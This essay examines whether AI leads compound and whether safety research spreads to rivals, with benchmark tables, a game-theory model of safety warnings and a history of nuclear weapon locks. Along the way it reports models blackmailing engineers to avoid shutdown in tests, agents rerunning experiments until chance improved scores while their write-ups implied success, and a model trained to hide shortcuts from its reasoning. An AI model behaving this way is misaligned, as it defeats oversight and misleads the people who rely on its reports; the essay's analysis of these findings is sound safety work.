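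Laggards can also buy computing power with outside funding. In a late-November comparison in *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts annualized revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on computing and OpenAI $750 billion, many times their annual revenue. xAI, founded in 2023, used investors' money to build a model that briefly topped one capability index in July 2025.

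Having the most computing power hasn't guaranteed first place. According to *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, OpenAI had about 35 percent more computing power than Anthropic. But Anthropic concentrated on language models, coding and business customers, and in 2026 it overtook OpenAI, first in business spending on model access and then in annualised revenue.

User data could help the leader if companies can train models directly on users' reactions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that this could help closed laboratories, which keep their models' weights private, pull ahead of open-weight developers. But ChatGPT had far more users than its competitors for years, and this did not keep OpenAI in front. Google can also reach billions of people through its older products, so a laggard can still have plenty of users to learn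 from.

Talented people may prefer to work for the leader, especially if its shares are rising. However, they can leave and take what they know with them. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Karpf reports that competitors have offered top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay, which a laggard with rich investors can afford.

Businesses that use AI through software can often switch models easily. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Willison tried it the same day by changing the web address, key and model name in a tool he already had (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The new model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Switching is harder for a company that has built its work around one model's quirks, or for a person whose chatbot remembers years of conversations.

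Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that models are largely interchangeable and that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, but thinks leading companies can still earn money by staying ahead. If he is right, weak lock-in gives a leader more reason to hurry, since it can't rely on income from an old model. But it also means a leader that loses customers during a pause can win them back with its next model.

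### How long leads in AI have lasted

OpenAI had a clear lead after it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. It has since lost and regained first place several times. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single capability index. The top-scoring company on this index changed six times in less than eleven months.

| Date | New highest score | Company | Score |
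|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

Some of these changes are practically ties. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, while the confidence interval for each score was about ten points wide. Even so, no company was widening a lead over the others.

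Anthropic is missing from the table. In November 2025, its best model was more than three points behind Google's. By October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google had fallen back after February, but its new Gemini 4 Argon brought it closer to the front than it had been since. In late November, Parekh gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the same score, although OpenAI had disclosed a two-week pause in training in August. One short pause is a weak test, but OpenAI remained in contention.

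Commentators disagree about which companies are still contenders. Parekh describes a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, published eight days later, describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than before). If OpenAI does fall behind, the first mover will have lost to a company that started later.

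### Open-weight models as a measure of the gap

Open-weight models offer a longer record of how quickly laggards catch up. According to SemiAnalysis, open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in early 2023. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by December of that year.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each open-weight model became available with the date a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high.

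| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These figures make the gap look smaller than it usually is, because a model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Jamie Dborin had forecast in *Prediction* that an open model would reach the frontier on that second date. The gap had not closed, but it was not clearly longer than in 2024.

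Catching up can also take less computing power than leading. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but unless it is far too high, Kimi K2.5 still took less computing power to train.

Other measurements give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Mantell and Stewart report six to seven months for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's average was three months in an earlier estimate and four months for the period since January 2026. The gap may have lengthened slightly, but using a different set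 of models could easily change the estimate by a month.

A gap that stays the same in months can still grow in capability, as the example of two companies that both speed up shows. Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores hint at such growth. In October, Willison reported that it scored 55 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points below the best model. By December 4, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points below the top closed models. But Raschka notes that the tests behind this index change from one version to the next, so some of the increase may come from changes in the tests.

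### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest case for a compounding lead is that AI can help build better AI. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI systems can already automate a major part of this work. Clark cites measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined by how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours by early 2026.

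The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they looked at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation.

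The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also be catching up, which would be poor evidence that leaders pull away. It was behind the frontier in late 2025 and level with it a year later, so it must have been improving faster than the frontier.

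Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Capability comes from training with more computing power and from using better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model they matter equally, so the output is proportional to

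(experimental computing power)^½ × (labour)^½

Finding methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary speed-up today at about ten times. Anthropic employees informally report about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence earlier in the year.

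Cotra thinks this process could compound very quickly, with better models supplying more labour to build better ones. If the trend continued, it would lead to superintelligence within a year. But her formula also limits the acceleration, because each further doubling in the pace of discovery takes four times the labour if computing power for experiments stays the same. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this finding because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

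Work that AI can't do may also limit how much AI speeds up research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tries to infer research speed from the amount of code Anthropic produces. If coding takes up half of a project and the other half can't be made faster, even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

### What happened when AI worked alone

Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a research project from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, and compared their results with a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

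GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by adapting older techniques. On a more generous count it achieved 35 percent, but its method also made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups implied success. Newer models that had information about the human method did better but still couldn't fully match it.

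*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It argues that benchmarks of narrow tasks with checkable answers overstate agents' abilities, because much of research is deciding what to try and judging whether the result means anything.

These results are consistent with METR's. AI that can't invent a method alone may still write code and run experiments for people who can. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Epoch tested only one problem, with models that are no longer the newest. Together, the findings suggest that AI now makes good research teams much faster but doesn't replace them. If so, a leader's advantage still depends partly on its researchers, whom rivals can hire, and on experiments, for which rivals can buy computing power.

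### Whether rivals are speeding up too

If every company's research accelerates at the same level of capability, the leader's capability advantage grows, but the laggards don't fall more months behind. Amodei says that AI has begun to speed up AI development across the industry, not only at Anthropic.

There is some evidence that companies differ in how much they are accelerating. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early warning threshold by July. FutureSearch reports that Google lists Gemini 4 Argon as not having reached Google's own thresholds for automated research. The companies define these thresholds differently, so this doesn't show that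 Google is accelerating less.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently believes it has knowledge that its rivals lack and could use. Part of its lead therefore consists of secrets, and that part may last only until employees leave or competitors make the same discoveries.

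### Copying and secrecy

Laggards can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a leader has spent a great deal teaching its model to solve hard programming problems. A laggard can put thousands of such problems to that model, collect the answers, and train its own model on them, skipping much of the trial and error that the leader paid for. The laggard's model may or may not also pick up the leader's safeguards.

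Distillation narrows the measured gap, but it can make a laggard look more independent than it is. The laggard needs a stronger model to copy, so copying alone is unlikely to put it ahead. A distilled model may also do better on familiar tests than on new ones, which could help explain why open-weight models trail by more on private benchmarks. However, tuning models to public tests would produce the same pattern.

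Unreleased models, by contrast, can make the real gap wider than public scores suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer once its internal models are included. Raschka likewise warns that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Laggards have unreleased models too, so the effect on the gap depends on which company is holding back more.

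A leader can also limit copying by keeping its best model private. It could then use the model for research, while rivals couldn't train on its outputs. This is the most likely way for only the leader to speed up, as in the example, and public benchmarks would be slow to show it.

The clearest sign that a lead was compounding would be that it grew in months over several generations of models, counting unreleased models and comparing rivals with similar computing power. For example, rivals might take six months to match one of the leader's models, nine months to match the next, and sixteen to match the one after that. A wider gap in benchmark points would not be enough, because the gap could also widen when everyone accelerates together.

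## Whether AI safety research reaches rivals and gets used

The third premise of the free-riding argument is that a leader's safety work reaches its rivals and that they can use it. For this to happen, the leader has to make the work public or let it leak. Rivals also need the skills and computing power to apply it, and have to think it worth the effort.

### What leading developers publish

Leading developers publish safety research, including some they use in their own products. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) explains how Anthropic corrected a serious fault in its models. In fictional tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down.

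Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests, using only answers in which the model had behaved well. This helped surprisingly little, but training worked much better when the answers also explained why the model was behaving well. The most efficient training data consisted of conversations very different from the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The table gives the amount of training data in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a single word.

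| Extra training | Tokens | Bad behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

They also published their method, in which Claude drafts a dilemma based on one part of its constitution (Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave), improves the draft, answers it, and then rewrites the answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without the final rewrite, the model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

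A competitor can also learn from failures. Training a model on cases like those in the tests could bring its test score close to zero without improving its behaviour in separate audits. A company that didn't know this might adopt this easy remedy and believe it had solved the problem.

Google disclosed a mistake of its own in October 2026. In a small training run unconnected with any released model, it had accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model then mentioned shortcuts 61 percent less often, but signs of them in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The penalty had taught the model not to mention its shortcuts, and the share it left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

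Rivals can use this finding at almost no cost, because they only have to avoid the same mistake, but they have to notice it first. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work to the public, while the figures were deep inside a long technical report. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) drew attention to what was only "a short snippet".

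### Why some safety research stays private

Developers also withhold much of their research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that July that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. These practices have weakened the custom of open publication, which Blomquist and colleagues relied on when they called safety knowledge a public good.

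Companies often leave safety results unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks and many results are too small to justify the time. A company may also fear for its reputation, because publishing a fault invites questions that companies that never looked for it don't face. The blackmail tests found the same fault in several companies' models, but many news articles were about Claude because Anthropic had published the research.

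Some safety methods also make models more capable, so a company that published them would lose part of its lead. For example, a way for AI to help people check work too difficult for them to judge alone makes it easier to catch a dangerous model. It also makes it easier to train a better one, because the developer can reward good work that it could not previously recognise. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's findings about its research speed.

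Legal risk can also keep a company from publishing safety research. A report about a dangerous flaw records what the company knew and when, and someone the model later harms could use it in court. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this stops a paper, since companies that withhold research rarely explain why.

### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

A developer can reveal how far ahead it is without publishing technical details. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It limited access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the affected programs. Competitors could infer that Anthropic had built a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

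Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has solid evidence that something it has built is dangerous and can either warn the public or say nothing. If it warns, defenders can act, which reduces the risk of an accident that would harm both the laboratory and its rival. But the rival also hears the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research.

The warning gives the rival one reason to slow down and another to hurry. It confirms that this kind of research is dangerous. But advanced projects turn up dangerous capabilities more often, so it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead. As long as the rival can still catch up, that makes speed more valuable. The rival's gain from speeding up is

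v − c − h

where *v* is the commercial value of moving early, *c* is the cost and *h* is the extra danger that the warning has confirmed. In Ding's example, *v* is 10 if the laboratory is advanced and 0 if it isn't, while *c* and *h* are both 3. The rival should therefore speed up if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. Among all laboratories that find a danger, 70 percent are advanced, so if every one of them gave a warning, the rival would always speed up.

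But laboratories choose whether to warn. The gain from warning is

b − k − Kx

Here *b* is the laboratory's benefit from a warning, and *k* is the cost of preparing the warning, which varies from case to case between 0 and 12. The chance that the rival speeds up is *x*. If it does, the laboratory loses *K*, which is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other.

Suppose *b* is 4 and the rival speeds up after every warning. An advanced laboratory then warns only if preparing the warning costs less than 1, while the others warn if it costs less than 3. Advanced laboratories would issue only 44 percent of warnings, so speeding up would not benefit the rival. If the rival never sped up, all laboratories would be equally willing to warn, advanced ones would issue 70 percent of warnings, and speeding up would benefit the rival again. The equilibrium lies between these cases, with the rival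 speeding up after 61 percent of warnings. Advanced laboratories then report 18 percent of the dangers they find, and the others report 28 percent.

Rewarding laboratories with money, good publicity or legal protection could encourage them to give more warnings. The next table applies Ding's formulas to several sizes of reward. The last column compares the number of accidents with the number when nobody can give warnings.

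| Reward | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Accidents per 100,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | 20 fewer |
| 1.7 | 11% | 18% | 38% | 39 fewer |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | 24 fewer |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | 77 more |

A small reward helps, but a large one does more harm than good. A higher reward leads more of the advanced laboratories to send warnings, which makes warnings more worth chasing, so the rival chases more of them. This deters just enough advanced laboratories to keep their share of warnings at 60 percent in the first three rows. An official who checked only the accuracy of the warnings and the mix of laboratories sending them would not notice that the race was speeding up.

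When there is no reward, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely in this model. The laboratory would suffer from the accident and loses when its rival speeds up, so it warns only if the help to defenders outweighs the danger of a faster race. A reward can persuade it to warn even when the help doesn't outweigh the danger. Voluntary warnings also may not make an accident less likely if they mainly protect the laboratory's own customers while the faster race endangers other people. If the benefit of warning is small enough, as in the first row, every laboratory may stay silent because it expects its rival to treat any warning as a sign of progress.

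A confidential channel works better than a larger reward. Suppose laboratories can also report to defenders without their rivals finding out, and that these reports are two thirds as useful as public warnings. At a reward of 3.25, the rival then speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and there are 159 fewer accidents per 100,000 projects, compared with 24 fewer without the channel. Advanced laboratories report 31 percent of the dangers they find. If the rival sped up after public warnings any more often, every advanced laboratory would switch to the confidential channel, and the rival would no longer have a reason to respond to public warnings.

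The numbers are illustrative, and Ding can't show that Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI widened its programme of cybersecurity tools for trusted users soon afterwards, but it had been running the programme since February. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of a rival's progress in general. It said it had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

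In Ding's model, the rival uses the news of progress and not the safety research, so this reason for secrecy is not free-riding. The reason applies more to discoveries about danger than to methods like the one in *Teaching Claude Why*. It also depends on the race being close, because if the leader were too far ahead to catch, a warning could discourage the rival instead. In a close race, the laboratory with the most advanced systems has the strongest reason to say nothing, and it probably also has the most dangers to report.

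### What a rival needs before it can use the research

How much absorptive capacity a rival needs depends on the method. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could misuse alignment techniques, compares methods by cost and difficulty. Methods that work while somebody is using a finished model need little expertise and sometimes almost no computing power. Methods that change the model's weights need moderate to high amounts of both. Filtering the data for a model's initial training is the most demanding, because it takes very large amounts of computing power and control of the whole training process. A company that builds on another company's open-weight model can't filter the data it was originally trained on.

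Anthropic's recipe for ethical training is relatively cheap. It uses only three million tokens, a tiny amount of training data, and Claude Sonnet 4, an old model by late 2026, was good enough to write them. A rival would still need a clear statement of how its model should behave and tests that show whether the training worked. These requirements might stop a small start-up, but not a company such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, so when a strong laggard fails to adopt a published method like this, lack of ability is probably not the reason.

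### How four methods spread

The most widely adopted safety method is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI applied it to an instruction-following language model in January 2022 and to ChatGPT that November, and Meta used it for Llama 2 in July 2023. Anthropic used it too, but didn't learn of it from a competitor's publication. Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, now work there.

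This method spread widely because it made chatbots more pleasant and useful. Companies could recover the cost of the human ratings from their customers, and had a reason to adopt the method even if they didn't care about safety. The method also shows how safety work can speed up a race, since it helped turn language models into a profitable product.

The spread of written constitutions is less clear. In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. By January 2026 the company had a much longer constitution, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe as a 20,000-word document with a direct role in Claude's training. Fortune (2026) linked the approach to Anthropic's efforts to present Claude as the safer choice for businesses.

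Other developers also train their models to follow written principles. OpenAI published a specification of how its models should behave in May 2024. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a separate version of Beam, a newer model, on data about the principles it should follow. Neither case shows that the developer learned the idea from Anthropic, since writing down what a product should do is a common idea. Researchers working with Anthropic have made copying easier by releasing code that turns a document of principles into training texts. They tried this method on open models from Meta and Alibaba.

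Company safety frameworks are the best documented case. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. METR compared the three existing frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that all three companies had set levels of dangerous capability, described tests for them, and listed the protections a model would need on reaching them. The companies had also specified when they would stop development if their protections weren't good enough.

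The similarity of the documents, all published within eight months, suggests that the companies were influencing one another, and Amodei has said Anthropic deserves some of the credit. But governments were also asking for frameworks, and the Seoul summit gave other companies a reason to write one regardless of what Anthropic had done. Six months after the summit, the same three companies were still the only ones of the sixteen with detailed policies. A framework is also easier to copy than to follow, and the three companies have since made parts of theirs depend on what rivals do.

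The fourth method is to remove dangerous material from a model's training data so the model never learns it. In August 2025 EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute published experiments in which they removed texts relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic published work on filtering the same month. In October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to hacking in its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material about cyberattacks from both the training texts and the model's practice tasks but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

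Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results on its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro after filtering | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |

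Filtering doubled the share of hacking tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But this reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model, so the released version was still far better at hacking. The filtered model also stayed competitive as a product, scoring 65.7 percent on a programming test, close to the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The unfiltered version's score on that test would show more directly how much coding ability Moonshot lost by filtering.

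Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its unfiltered model would have scored above DeepSeek's, while the filtered one scored below it. Outside pressure may have contributed, since China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier. Moonshot did not credit a competitor's research, so the case shows that a laggard adopted an idea already circulating, but not that it copied a leader.

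Moonshot also published an account of measuring and reducing its model's hacking ability, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls unusually frank. The free-riding argument assumes that safety knowledge flows from leaders to laggards, but a leader could learn from Moonshot's experiment too.

Filtering has weaknesses that matter particularly for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports undoing filtering at fairly low cost in models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. In experiments on removing medical content, *DETER* (2026) estimated that a well-tuned filter would still let through 15 percent of medical documents, and a model can learn a lot from even a few.

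Two companies that say they filter their data may also do so in very different ways. The filtering described for Beam covers duplicates, sexual content and personal information, while more specific detection of individual harms is still planned.

### Safeguards in open-weight and distilled models

Recent tests suggest that laggards have gained capabilities faster than they have adopted safeguards. In July 2026, British and American government testers evaluated Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write attack code or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The testers had switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full abilities, so these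 results don't compare how well Kimi K3 and the American models refuse dangerous requests.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in a broader comparison from December, leading models differed greatly in how safely they behaved as agents, and the open-weight models did worst. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index that month, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, even when users try common tricks to get around refusals, while still answering harmless ones. Repeating tests like these over several generations of models could show whether laggards catch up in safety as quickly as they do in capability.

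Some of the difference comes from releasing the weights, regardless of what the developer knows about safety. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block accounts and improve its filters, but it can't do this for copies on other people's machines. Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards controlled by the developer. Some of the leaders' safety practices are therefore useless to an open-weight laggard, even one willing to pay for them.

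A laggard that trains its model on a careful model's answers, a practice called distillation, could pick up that model's caution without investing in safety itself, but there is little direct evidence on whether this happens. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its other abilities would imply. If a stronger model refuses to write attack code, its answers contain none for the laggard's model to learn from. But that would be a gap in Kimi K3's skills rather than a safeguard, since the model still tried to hack when the testers asked.

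A laggard that collects a leading model's answers to programming problems may see very few refusals or ethical judgments. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* also suggest that copying a model's actions is a poor way to copy its values. Examples of good behaviour alone reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, and most of the improvement came from examples that explained the reasons for the behaviour. Those experiments trained Claude on text from Claude, so a rival's model might respond differently.

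A developer can deliberately use distillation to pass on safety as well as ability. Beam's developer trained one teacher model for ability and another for safety and alignment, then trained a single model to learn from both. But the developer still had to run a separate programme of safety training to produce the second teacher.

### The worry that safety research spreads too little

These cases support the worry that laggards will ignore the leader's research, which is almost the opposite of free-riding. Adopting a safety method can take up computing power, delay a release or make a model less useful, and without a common rule a company can decline to do it.

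In the earlier worked example with a shared hazard, the leader was worse off when the laggard ignored its safety research than when the laggard free-rode by copying it.

Some people in the AI safety movement take this further and argue that safety research can make the world more dangerous when no law requires anyone to use it. When researchers discover that models need another safeguard, cautious laboratories adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones don't. If more capable models attract more investment and help to build their successors, the reckless laboratories pull further ahead, and the most powerful AI is eventually built by a more reckless company than it would have been without the research. On this view, donors should spend more on regulation and perhaps less on research.

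The argument is valid, but it assumes that a lead compounds, for which the evidence is mixed, and that safety work slows laboratories down, which is true of only some research. Suppose two laboratories each need twelve months to build a model, and the cautious one spends another two months on safety. Research showing that it should run a further month of tests would put it three months behind its rival, while research that let it do the same safety work in one month would put it only one month behind. *Teaching Claude Why* is partly research of the time-saving kind, since its best training set achieved the same test result with about 1/28 of the data.

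Anthropic also fits this argument poorly, because it has adopted many safety practices and still reached the front of the field by October 2026. Perhaps the practices so far have burdened it little, as the company said of its existing protections when it weakened its policy, and more demanding ones would make it lose the lead. But its record shows that a laboratory that adopts safety methods doesn't inevitably fall behind.

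A single careful company could help by showing that a method works and is affordable, which would make it harder for others to call it impractical. Sceptics reply that a company would keep a really valuable alignment method secret, and that companies mostly publish research they don't use in their products. *Teaching Claude Why* answers part of this objection, because Anthropic published methods it was already using to train Claude, but it doesn't show that rivals will follow.

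### What spreads, and at what cost

The third premise is therefore more accurate for some kinds of safety work than for others.

| Kind of safety work | How far it spreads | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge: methods and lessons from mistakes | Freely, once public | Developers keep some of it secret |
| Safety knowledge: evidence of new dangers | Freely if announced, but leaders have reason to stay silent | Warnings can reveal progress |
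| Safety practice that improves the product | Widely, at a cost that customers help to repay | Skill and computing power |
| Safety practice that mainly protects other people | At a cost, and unevenly | Rivals can decline to adopt it |
| Delay | Hardly at all | Each developer must give up its own time |

A laggard that follows Anthropic's published method doesn't have to pay for the experiments behind it, but still has to pay to train and test its own model.

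## Safety knowledge between rival states: nuclear weapons and space flight

AI companies have only a few years' experience of sharing safety methods or keeping them secret. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same choice from the early 1960s, first over nuclear weapons and then over space flight. Enough of that history is now public to trace what each side knew, when the other side learned it, and whether the other side used it.

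### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until somebody enters the right code. The United States developed PALs because it worried about its own side. It had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes fears that an ally might seize one or that "a psychotic" might try to fire it. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks.

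In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner listed four aims for a lock, in order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop a single deranged person from firing a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirement that the United States control it.
3. Keep troops from using it without permission in a crisis or a battle.
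4. Make it useless to anyone who stole it.

Existing precautions partly met the first aim. The last could not be met because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. The equipment available in 1962 was simple. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock with a numerical code. Some bombs that were hard to modify would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

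Military commanders had objected that no device could make a weapon both safer and readier for use. Wiesner replied that any level of command could hold the codes to the locks. In an emergency, the government could release them to the officer guarding the weapon, who could then fire it as quickly as before. Wiesner also thought the locks were so simple that they would not make the weapons less reliable. Locking every weapon assigned to NATO would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose this option, the most extensive of five.

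The locks were a safety practice that cost very little. The United States would have wanted them even if the Soviet Union had never fitted them, because they protected it from its own soldiers and allies. The halt in deliveries was a delay, but it held back weapons meant for allies at a time when the United States had far more weapons than the Soviet Union.

### Telling the Soviet Union

A Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could have killed millions of Americans and started a war. This shared hazard gave the United States a reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described American safeguards in a public speech. The Americans shared the idea of a coded lock and the reasons for having one, but not the designs.

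The Soviet Union later had coded locks too. It is hard to tell how much the American disclosure helped, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep generals from firing missiles without orders. But the Americans lost almost nothing by disclosing their locks, because knowing that a rival locks its bombs doesn't help anyone build a better bomb.

*Keep your enemies safer*, by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four later, less generous decisions. The United States shared basic safety technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. It shared much more complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007, but withheld such technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around 2000.

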